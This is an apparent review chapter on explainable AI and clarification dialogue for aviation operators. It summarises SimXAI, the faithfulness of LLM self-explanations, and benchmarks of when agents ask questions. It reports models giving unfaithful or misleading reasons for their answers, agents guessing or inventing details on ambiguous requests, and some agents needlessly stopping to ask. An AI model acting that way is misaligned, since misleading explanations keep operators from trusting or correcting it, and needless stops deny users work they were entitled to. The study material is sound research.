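By 2026, general language models could choose and call software functions without special training, which made a hand-built grammar unnecessary. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) replaced TalkToModel's translation and templates with one small language model of 8 billion parameters. The language model receives descriptions of 11 functions, such as "explain why not" and "explain what if", which the researchers based on the question bank. One function reports the overall performance of the model being explained, but no separate function reports that model's confidence in a single prediction, which a controller would need.

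The language model first decides whether a question requires a function at all. If it does, the model picks one and extracts the arguments, meaning the values that the function needs. It then goes through a loop:

- If an argument is missing, it searches the conversation so far.
- If the conversation contains the argument, it fills it in.
- If not, it asks the user.
- Once it has every argument, the software runs the function, and the language model puts the result into words.

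If a controller asked such a system "What if it slows to 440?", the question would include the speed but not the aircraft. The loop would fill in the aircraft if the controller had just been asking about it, and otherwise ask which one was meant. This supplies missing arguments, but it doesn't catch wrong ones. If the controller had mentioned both aircraft, the system could choose the first without telling the controller, who meant the second.

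When the language model decides at the outset that no function is needed, it answers from its own general knowledge, and the reply may read just like a calculated one. A control-room display should therefore mark which answers the software has calculated.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how the new design, SimXAI, improves on TalkToModel. After a question about a glucose level of 50, a user asked TalkToModel, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept the glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and predicted diabetes. SimXAI changed the glucose to 105 and correctly reported that the model still predicted no diabetes. But TalkToModel's answer stated both values, so an attentive user could have caught the error.

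Other recent systems divide the work in the same way. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a language model chooses from a fixed set of explanation methods and ordinary code runs the chosen method, to reduce the risk of made-up explanations. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), a system for models of energy consumption, can send the language model's provider only the user's question and descriptions of the functions. This keeps the data private, which would matter to an airline or a control centre.

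### How well SimXAI works

Nguyen and colleagues tested the steps separately. SimXAI chose the right function for 86 percent of 462 single questions. In longer conversations, it chose the right function for 92.5 percent of questions about sentiment analysis and 96 percent of questions about heart rates. Its answers accurately reported what the functions returned in 93.6 percent of cases for sentiment analysis and 91.5 percent for heart rates.

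If errors in choosing a function and in reporting its result are independent, the system would do both steps correctly for about 87 percent of questions in the longer conversations. These tests were small, and the one for reporting accuracy used 71 question-and-answer pairs. Another language model wrote the conversations, and five members of the research group rated their realism 3.75 out of 5.

The researchers also ran a study with 30 laypeople recruited online. Each person used both the original TalkToModel and a version that handled conversation with SimXAI. Both systems used the same diabetes model and explanation methods.

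| Measure | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Messages per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Time for about nine questions | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

The improvement is large under both scoring methods, and 80 percent of participants preferred SimXAI. Because only the conversational part differed, the study shows that misread questions and rigid answers can keep good explanations from helping users.

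Participants could use the SimXAI assistant while they answered the questions, which included the number of columns in the dataset and the prediction for a particular patient. This was closer to looking things up than to learning, so the scores measure how well people found answers, not what understanding they retained.

TalkToModel's score also varied between studies. Healthcare workers in the 2022 study answered 91.8 percent of questions correctly with it, while laypeople in the 2026 study answered only 59.0 percent correctly, again on diabetes data. The newer study deliberately included questions that required follow-ups, which TalkToModel handles poorly. In both studies, the developers of the winning system chose the questions. Controllers would ask different ones, so neither score predicts how well such a system would perform in a control room.

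### Two ways for an explanation to be unfaithful

Suppose the forecast for 450 knots returns 4.7 miles and the language model writes that the aircraft will stay safely separated. The sentence misstates a correct calculation. SimXAI's scores of 93.6 and 91.5 percent measure this kind of faithfulness, and at those rates one answer in every 12 to 16 misreports its source. Templates largely prevent such errors. To combine flexible conversation with reliable numbers, a designer could have a language model interpret the question and a template produce the answer, or display the function's output next to the model's sentence.

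The computed explanation can also be wrong about the model. The imaginary conflict tool uses only the gap between the two aircraft's arrival times. If an explanation method attributed the tool's warning to the aircraft's altitudes, the answer would be wrong about the tool even if it reported the method's output perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues did not test for this, but they warn that a response can be faithful to a misleading output.

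TalkToModel does include a check of this second kind. There are several methods for computing feature importance, and they can disagree. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single case, while SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs using a formula from game theory. TalkToModel runs both, LIME with four settings, and tests each ranking by adding small random changes to the inputs it puts at the top:

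score = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k inputs)|

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case x. For each method, the software adds up the scores for the top input, the top two and so on, up to half of the inputs. It keeps the method with the highest total, because disturbing the inputs that matter should change the output most. For the imaginary tool that warns of abandoned landings, suppose that small changes in excess height move the estimate by 6 percentage points on average, and small changes in excess speed move it by 2. A method that ranks height first would then score higher than one that ranks speed first.

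This test selects the best available explanation, which may still be poor. It is also only one way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they use substitute measures that rest on different assumptions, and conclusions can vary across tasks and models. The thesis calls validation an open problem. That may be why EASA offers no means of compliance for EXP-17, its objective that explanations be valid.

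What-if answers largely avoid the second failure because the model itself produces them. This is a good reason to encourage operators to ask "what if" instead of "why" when a learned component is involved, as long as the hypothetical case is within that component's domain. Several what-if answers can also show a controller roughly why the system gave a warning. If the forecast improves when the second aircraft flies at 450 knots and the conflict disappears at 440, that aircraft's speed matters.

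### Language models that explain themselves

In TalkToModel and SimXAI, the language model passes on explanations of a different model. If the AI-based system is itself a language model, an operator can ask it why it gave an answer and will get a fluent reason, but it is hard to know whether that reason is what caused the answer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea of a system that explains its decisions back to MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. MYCIN worked from rules that people had written, so it could list the ones it had applied. A language model has no such list. Its strategies come from training and "arrive inscrutable to us", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text.

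Some of the reasons a model gives cannot fully explain its answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) put 4,834 pairs of opposite questions to 15 commercial and open models, plus an untuned one for comparison, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. For example, they asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and, separately, the reverse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no to both. It reasoned from the hemispheres for one question, and for the other argued that places on different continents cannot really be south of each other.

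By a strict criterion, this happened with 13 percent of the pairs for the worst model, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.04 percent for the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The different wording may have led the models to recall different facts, but the researchers also found traces of the bias inside a model before it started to reason.

Language models are also bad at finding the smallest change to an input that would alter their own answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict incomes, house prices or heart disease using two to four facts. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every one and find the true smallest change.

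When simply asked for a change that would alter the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the maximum size and number of rooms and floors in 46 percent of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one that was too small. On the income task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent.

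A language model with the same weakness might tell a controller that the conflict would disappear if the second aircraft slowed to 200 knots, which is true but useless. If asked for the smallest change, it might suggest 470 knots, which would leave the aircraft only 3.5 miles apart. A program that searches through the speeds easily finds the correct answer, 446 knots.

Larger models may be better at this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit short texts so that the model's own classification of each text would change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship with general ability, but they used a harder test, comparing each suggestion with the true smallest change. When Kalyvas and colleagues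 first asked a model to identify its key reasons, its edits looked more sensible to people but changed its answer less often, so explanations that look better can be less faithful.

"Why not" answers have a similar problem. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among several candidate answers and name a fact missing from the description of one they rejected. About 32 percent of the specific complaints named a fact that the description already contained.

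When the description did lack the fact, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one test with three models and four options, the added fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two had an effect, it was the fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But Rastogi found no clear difference with other models or with six options. With six options, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the rejected candidate's description than in the description of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

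### Evidence that self-explanations are useful

An imperfect explanation can still help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Other language models tried to predict each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

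gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, for example, counts as a gain of 25 percent, because it is 5 of the 20 points possible. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger.

However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the principle it had cited implied that it would continue again.

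About one in 13 of GPT-5.2's explanations was misleading in this way. An operator could not tell which ones, since they read as well as the others. The study found no clear improvement with size among the commercial models, so newer and larger models will not necessarily give more faithful explanations.

Training can make explanations more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone staying late to finish a colleague's report might change the apparent motive from helping to taking credit. They rewarded two models for explanations that mentioned the added words when those words had changed the answer and left them out when they had not.

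The correlation between influence and mention, where 1 is perfect, rose from near zero to as high as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new tasks but only weakly to other kinds of influence, such as a user's stated opinion. In a separate experiment, models trained only to predict which words would change their answers learned to do so but still rarely mentioned those words in their explanations.

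Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model often needs training before it can describe its own internal workings, but then describes them better than another model with the same training can. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that as a model's behaviour changed, its trained self-explanations changed to match, although the training examples stayed the same.

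*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that a model's advantage in describing its own internal workings follows from the architecture, because the model already works in its own internal format while any other model has to translate it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

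An operator can test a stated reason like any other claim about the system, without settling this dispute. Suppose a language model recommends diverting to one airport, and its stated reason is that the runway at another is too short. Software can increase the second runway's length in the input and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, runway length probably didn't decide it. Even irrelevant edits sometimes change a model's choice, so the software should also try one of those for comparison. It should repeat both tests several times, because the same input can produce different answers. This takes time, so it is better suited to testing before a system enters service than to a diversion when fuel is low.

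## When a system should ask, and how misunderstandings are repaired

A system sometimes has to ask a question before it can answer one. SimXAI, for instance, asks the user for any value that neither the question nor the earlier conversation supplies. A system that works alongside an operator has other reasons to ask as well. Suppose an assistant plans the order of arriving aircraft for a controller and sends them instructions. It might ask a question in order to:

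- get missing information ("How long will the runway stay closed?")
- clarify an instruction ("Is 270 a heading or a flight level?")
- obtain a cross-check ("Hold the second aircraft for ten minutes. Confirm?")
- make the controller think again ("Would this order still work if the wind changed?")

A system may ask the controller a question to fill a gap in what it knows, either because information is missing or because an instruction is unclear. It may also ask as a cross-check against its own errors, or to guard against the controller's errors by making the controller think again. In that last case, the system usually has an answer already. All four kinds of question take the controller's attention away from something else.

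### Weighing a question against a guess

A system should ask when the expected loss that the reply would avoid is greater than the cost of interrupting:

ask if (p − r) × L > c

Here p is the chance of a mistake if the system acts at once, r is the chance that remains after the reply, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the loss from the interruption.

Suppose the assistant has a 15 percent chance of misreading an instruction, a mistake does 100 units of harm and an interruption does 5. Acting at once does 15 units of harm on average. Asking does only 5 if the reply is always right, but the controller may mishear the question or answer without thinking. If a 10 percent chance of a mistake remains after the reply, asking does an average of 5 + 10 = 15 units of harm, and the two options are equally good.

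The table shows how other changes affect the choice. Except in the second row, the reply is always right.

| Situation | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 15 | 5 | Ask |
| The reply leaves a 10 percent chance of a mistake | 15 | 15 | Either |
| The controller is busy, so an interruption costs 20 | 15 | 20 | Act |
| The reply takes 20 seconds, and each second of delay costs 0.6 | 15 | 17 | Act |
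| A mistake costs only 20 | 3 | 5 | Act |
| The controller is busy, but a mistake costs 1,000 | 150 | 20 | Ask |

Workload can count twice, because a busy controller is costlier to interrupt and also more likely to give a wrong answer.

Often the system has a third option, which is to announce its interpretation and go ahead unless the controller objects: "Heading 270, sending in five seconds." If listening to this adds 1 to the total and the controller catches four out of five mistakes, the total is 1 + 3 = 4, which is slightly better than asking. If the controller is distracted and catches only one in five, the total is 1 + 12 = 13. An announcement is useful only if the controller still has time to stop the action.

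*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language-model agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it works out how much better its best action would be, on average across the possible replies, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It then asks the question with the highest positive result, or acts if no result is positive.

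The usual alternative, asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a single threshold, ignores what is at stake. In one of the tests, naming the right disease was worth ten times as much as naming the right animal in a guessing game. The method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, diagnosis, flight choice and shopping.

The researchers chose the penalties in those tests. In a control room, someone would have to assign values to a loss of separation and to a few seconds of a controller's attention. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: interruption, delay and, when questions are excessive, loss of trust. Loss of trust is the easiest to leave out because no single question does much damage, but controllers can learn to ignore needless questions just as they do needless warnings.

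### How uncertainty triggers a question

To use the rule, a system has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed an early method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which. The method, called KnowNo, has four steps:

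1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The software keeps every option that scores above a cut-off.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Engineers collect a set of situations, for instance 400, in which they know the right option, and record the score the model gave it each time. If they want the robot to succeed 85 percent of the time, they set the cut-off so that the right option passes in at least 85 percent of these situations. (The basic formula requires 341 of the 400, one more than 85 percent.)

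Suppose the cut-off is 0.25 and a controller says "two seven zero". The model gives 0.55 to a heading and 0.35 to a flight level. Both values are above the cut-off, so the system asks which one the controller meant. If the aircraft is already at flight level 270, the model might give 0.92 to the heading, and the system would act without asking.

At least 85 percent of the time, the options kept will include the right one, even if the model's scores are poor measures of its accuracy. Unreliable scores only make the lists of options longer and the questions more frequent. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

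This guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly and that new situations resemble the 400 collected ones, so it would not hold for a controller's assistant in unusual traffic, where mistakes may matter most. The 85 percent is also an average, so a system could meet it by handling many easy requests well and a few dangerous ones badly. The method aims for a target success rate instead of weighing the harm of a mistake against the harm of an interruption. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as an interruption and replies are reliable, the system should ask whenever its chance of a mistake is above 5 percent.

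### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

Recent studies of language-model agents mostly test them on office work, shopping or programming tasks, usually with software simulating the user. They measure how well the agents judge when to ask, but not how operators would respond.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, 45 of which were ambiguous. One ambiguous request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two with that subject. The models were instructed to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking first in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous runs. This rate ranged from 20 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Across models, the rate was 11 percent for standalone items and 76 percent for items that belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or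 a recurring meeting.

A test that checks only the final result can miss cases where the agent guessed, because some guesses are right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs on unclear requests. In 69 of them, the agent had made a choice while at least two meanings were still possible.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured missed and needless questions together. Each of their 300 database and programming tasks had three to five gaps that an agent could fill only by asking. They counted a question as needless if it matched none of the gaps.

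| Model | Gaps missed, database | Needless questions, database | Gaps missed, programming | Needless questions, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

These models completed 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks when they had all the information, but 5 to 39 percent when they had to work out what to ask. A language model judged whether each question matched a gap in the information, so some of the "needless" questions may have been sensible but too broad.

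Newer models also ask questions they don't need to. In the business-system tasks of *AutoBuddy* (2026), agents stopped to ask in 28.9 percent of executions. They often mistook two separate tasks on the same account for contradictory instructions. On three of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed them in all nine attempts.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with simulated users who phrased requests in their own words. Only 24 percent of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up for the less precise requests.

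*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely respond to one by asking for clarification. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing details. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than leaving the detail out, because agents may notice that a detail is missing but often make a confident wrong assumption about a vague one. Controllers also use vague phrases, such as "the second one".

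Training helps agents decide when to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and correctly decided whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases, vague or clear. It did clearly better than agents using the other methods in the comparison, but still failed to ask about roughly one in seven vague instructions.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked for clarification when wording was ambiguous. When they did ask, they had often already acted and wanted to check that the result was right. Acting first and checking afterwards is efficient when an action is easy to undo, but it would be unsuitable for a system that sends instructions to aircraft.

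### When to interrupt

A question worth asking can still come at a bad time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of people at work. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that results depend on when an interruption comes, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured how hard it is to recover from a badly timed one. Both studies suggest waiting for a natural break.

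But waiting can make the answer useless. Gulati and colleagues gave agents missing information at fixed points in a task and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Agents that never learned the goal solved 40 percent of tasks. They solved 78 percent when they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50 percent at three tenths, and 39 percent at seven tenths.

Missing details about where to find data stayed useful for longer than missing details about the goal. Agents solved 33 percent of tasks without the data details and 46 percent when they received them early. When they received them 90 percent of the way through, they solved only 25 percent, fewer than if they had never received them. Some of these results rest on very few tasks, but the difference between goals and data sources makes sense because everything an agent does depends on the goal.

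When the agents could ask questions at any time, GPT-5.2 did so in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so about halfway through on average, which was too late for questions about the goal.

Each question to an operator should therefore have a time after which it is too late to ask. For the two aircraft at 480 knots that will lose separation in 4.9 minutes, a question about which one to slow can wait 20 seconds while the controller finishes a radio call. It should not wait a minute, because by then slowing the second aircraft to 440 knots would no longer keep the two 5 miles apart. EASA would let a system interrupt a conversation only for something more urgent. If a pilot is talking to air traffic control, the system can show its message on a display.

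Counting questions is a crude measure of how much they burden people. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give each question a cost from 1 to 3:

cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

Reading effort and avoidability each run from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges agreed with this formula 75 percent of the time about which conversation took more effort.

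Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. The limits reduced the total burden on the simulated users by 36 to 73 percent, while the models kept 86 to 94 percent of their score without a limit. Having the models check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13 percent. How often a model asked questions did not predict how much it gained from asking.

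A fixed limit on questions would be risky in a control room, since the fourth question might be the important one. Keeping a record of earlier answers is a better idea to borrow. An assistant wastes the controller's attention when it asks for an aircraft's speed that the radar already shows, or asks twice how long a runway will be closed.

### Questions that make the operator think again

The asking rule also applies to questions about the operator's own reasoning, where p is the chance that the operator is wrong. Suppose a controller is wrong in one decision out of 20, and a question leads the controller to notice half of those mistakes. If a mistake causes a loss of 100 and a question a loss of 5, asking every time prevents an average loss of 2.5 per decision but adds a loss of 5. Asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 10 percent. The system therefore needs some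 sign of a mistake before it asks, such as a conflict between the controller's plan and the system's forecast.

*Questions* (2025) presents a taxonomy for a "reflection machine" that asks decision-makers questions instead of giving them recommendations. It draws on Socratic questioning, in which a teacher leads students to examine their own assumptions.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested a related idea on just over 200 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. One group received the AI's judgement with an explanation, another received the relevant information as a question, and a third received no feedback. In aviation, the explanation might be "Divert to the second airport, because the first runway is too short when wet", and the question "Is the first runway long enough when wet?"

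People who received questions recognised flawed statements significantly more often than the other two groups, and expressed more desire to check the information against other sources. This is good evidence that wording an explanation as a question can make people reason more carefully about an argument. It doesn't show that operators would catch an AI system's mistakes in live work. A pilot may have no time to reason through a question, and a leading question could make a pilot abandon a correct decision.

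Independent replications are hard to find. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends the technique based on this study, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with the system's actual users. Such questions are related to cognitive forcing, in which a system makes people think before showing them its advice.

### Acknowledgement and readback

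When an operator speaks to a system, the system should repeat what it has understood so that the operator can catch mistakes. Answers should state their assumptions for the same reason. If the system replies "Second aircraft, 440 knots" instead of "Understood", the operator can notice that the aircraft or speed is wrong. EASA likewise wants the language interface to be transparent enough for the user to detect a wrong interpretation easily.

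Pilots and controllers already have a routine for catching misunderstandings. The controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats the important parts (the readback), and the controller listens for differences. According to *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), a report on a large collection of air traffic recordings, previous studies found that between one in 100 and one in 16 communications contained errors. En-route controllers caught up to 90 percent of pilots' readback errors.

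Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in the abstract of *SCOPE* that readback anomalies play a part in about 80 percent of aviation incidents, but in the introduction they attribute that figure to miscommunication in general, which is much broader.

Readback is good at catching misheard words but less good at catching misinterpretations. Deng and colleagues cite the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, where a message about the order of departures was taken as permission to enter the runway. A pilot can repeat such a message perfectly and still misinterpret it. The readback would have to include the intended action, such as "holding short of the runway", to catch this kind of error.

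### Detecting and repairing a misunderstanding

A system can also look for signs of misunderstanding in people's actions. Suppose it passes on an instruction to descend to flight level 240, and the pilot replies "two four zero" but sets the autopilot to 25,000 feet. A system that checked only the spoken reply would miss the error. EASA lists other signs: an unexpected reply, the same request repeated several times in a short period, and a correction soon after an action.

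If a pilot selects flight level 250 when the system has a clearance to 240 on record, or repeats a request, that doesn't prove that anyone has misunderstood. The pilot may have just received a new clearance, or may be repeating the request because the system was slow. When the levels differ, the system should state the difference and ask, "Cleared to 240, selected 250. Which is correct?" If the aircraft is about to descend into other traffic, the system should give a warning instead.

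EASA's suggestions for repairing a misunderstanding include repeating the message with emphasis on the misunderstood part, asking for clarification, adding context and using a display or vibration. EASA does not rank them, but the cause of the misunderstanding can guide the choice. If noise drowned out a number, the system should repeat or display it. If the pilot heard every word but drew the wrong conclusion, repetition will probably not help, and the system should rephrase the message or give the reason for it. After one failed attempt in speech, it makes sense to switch to the display, since a second spoken attempt takes more time and may fail for the same reason.

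### Free conversation and fixed phraseology

In free conversation, an operator can say "slow the second one down a bit" without learning any commands, but the system has to work out which aircraft, how much slower and when. With fixed phraseology, the operator names the aircraft, the parameter and the value in a set order, for example "Speedbird 12, reduce speed, 220 knots". This makes a missing or impossible value easier to notice.

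Operators using a fixed phraseology have to remember its vocabulary and order, which is harder under stress, and its grammar may have no way to express an unusual problem. Pilots and controllers already know one such language, so they might need little extra training if a system used the same phrases. It would be sensible to use phraseology for instructions and free conversation for questions such as "why not 450?", where a misunderstanding does less harm.

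EASA wants speech-based systems to monitor the quality of the dialogue and switch from free to procedural language when it deteriorates. But it also says that procedural language is not an alternative to natural language in a noisy environment or when stress affects a person's voice. The two statements are compatible if the system distinguishes between causes of the deterioration. Fixed phrases can resolve ambiguity, but a microphone that cannot pick up "220" in a sentence may not pick it up in a command either. In that case the system should switch to a keyboard or a screen. EASA adds that simply muting the system is unacceptable, because the information still has to reach the operator.

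### How well machines understand air traffic speech

Speech recognition in air traffic control is very accurate on clean recordings but much less accurate over the radio. In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) trained a language model that processes sound directly. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, was 1.18 percent on simulated controller speech and 16.7 percent on real radio recordings with Czech accents. Chung also cites a system that reached an error rate of 9.82 percent on Southeast Asian accents after training on them.

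If word errors were independent, a ten-word instruction would contain no errors about 89 percent of the time at the lower rate and 16 percent at the higher one. In practice, errors probably cluster in the noisiest transmissions, so more instructions would be error-free. But word error rate counts all word errors equally, even though confusing "240" with "250" matters far more than missing a "good morning".

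A system can transcribe an instruction correctly and still misunderstand it. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked eight language models to extract the actions and details from 500 written instructions. With no examples, the best model, GPT-5.4, recovered everything important in 44 percent of the instructions. With rules and examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 61 percent. The scoring was strict, and sometimes counted a correct heading as an error because the model had put it under the wrong label. Other errors were real, including lost conditions. For example, "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" authorises a different action from "climb to flight level 350".

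Chang and colleagues also asked models whether 1,000 constructed readbacks were correct. Six models scored between 71 and 79 percent without examples or extra training. This is a poor result, since 70 percent of the readbacks were wrong and rejecting every one would have scored 70 percent. After training on similar examples, three small models scored between 93 and 95 percent. Deng and colleagues report 91 percent on a partly synthetic set that included kinds of exchange their system had not seen in training.

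Results are lower on real or more varied speech. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* cites a detection rate of 81 percent on recordings from Icelandic airspace. Chung cites a comparison in which people judged readbacks with 95.6 percent accuracy, while an automated system reached 59.9 percent.

Even at 94 percent accuracy, the monitor would produce mostly false alarms in live traffic because wrong readbacks, like poor decisions, are rare. If one readback in 100 is wrong and the monitor is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones, about six in seven of its alerts would be false. It could still be useful as a quiet highlight on the controller's screen, which demands less attention than a spoken interruption.

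These tests involve speech between pilots and controllers, not between a pilot and a cockpit assistant. A headset microphone would avoid the radio link, so recognition accuracy might be closer to the rate for clean recordings, although cockpit noise and stress would reduce it. A system should not rely on that accuracy for safety-critical numbers. It should display the number with the action it is about to take and, if there is time, wait for the pilot's confirmation.

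## Whether asking questions improves operators' understanding

An operator can ask a system a clear question, get a correct answer and still misunderstand how the system works. Before Asiana flight 214, an instructor could have exposed the pilot's misunderstanding by asking him what the autothrottle would do if it was in HOLD and the speed fell below the safe minimum. The pilot wrongly believed that it would add power. If asked only whether he understood the autothrottle, he might well have said yes.

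### How to test a mental model

Researchers test a person's mental model by setting tasks that require the person to use it. The table shows four kinds of test, applied to the hypothetical tool that estimates the chance of an abandoned landing.

| Test | Example question | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | This aircraft is 300 feet too high and has no tailwind. Will the tool give a warning? | Knowing roughly how the tool weighs its inputs |
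| Answer a what-if question | The tool gave the last flight 80 percent. Would it still have given a warning without the tailwind? | Knowing how a change in one input affects the output |
| Locate errors | For which flights are the tool's estimates least accurate? | Knowing where the tool has learned something false |
| Choose between versions | Here are explanations from two versions of the tool. Which will do better on new flights? | Telling sensible reasons from poor ones |

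*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls the first test forward simulation and the second counterfactual simulation.

A pilot who had never seen the tool would still predict many of its outputs, because any pilot expects trouble when an aircraft is high and fast with a tailwind. A good score by itself is therefore little evidence that a pilot understands the tool. Researchers can measure how well people predict the outputs before they see any explanation, or include cases where the tool is wrong, because pilots who rely only on their knowledge of landings would mispredict its output in those cases.

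Studies should also test understanding after participants lose access to the explanation system, because a pilot on approach has to predict what the automation will do without looking it up. Nguyen and colleagues did not do this when they tested SimXAI.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Researchers can ask people to rate their own understanding instead of testing it, but the ratings are often too high. People think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

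Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that their participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. Someone may therefore judge accurately how well they know which buttons to press, yet overestimate how well they understand the machine.

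Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same illusion with explanations of a machine-learning model. They showed people without technical training a table of 16 loan requests, with the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. One group of 107 people worked online, and another 40 took part by video call with a researcher.

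The online group rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 7 after seeing the estimates alone, and at 4.8 after exploring the explanations. The rating hardly changed after they wrote down how the model worked, or after they took a test of eight questions about its outputs. When they saw their test results, the average rating fell to 3.6, lower than before they had seen any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.7 questions correctly, compared with the 1.9 expected from guessing.

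Disappointment may explain part of that fall, but the low scores show that the earlier ratings were too generous. People also did not notice during the test how badly they were doing. In the supervised group, writing the explanation alone lowered the average rating from 4.6 to about 4.0. That group spent 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 for the online group, and may have taken the task more seriously.

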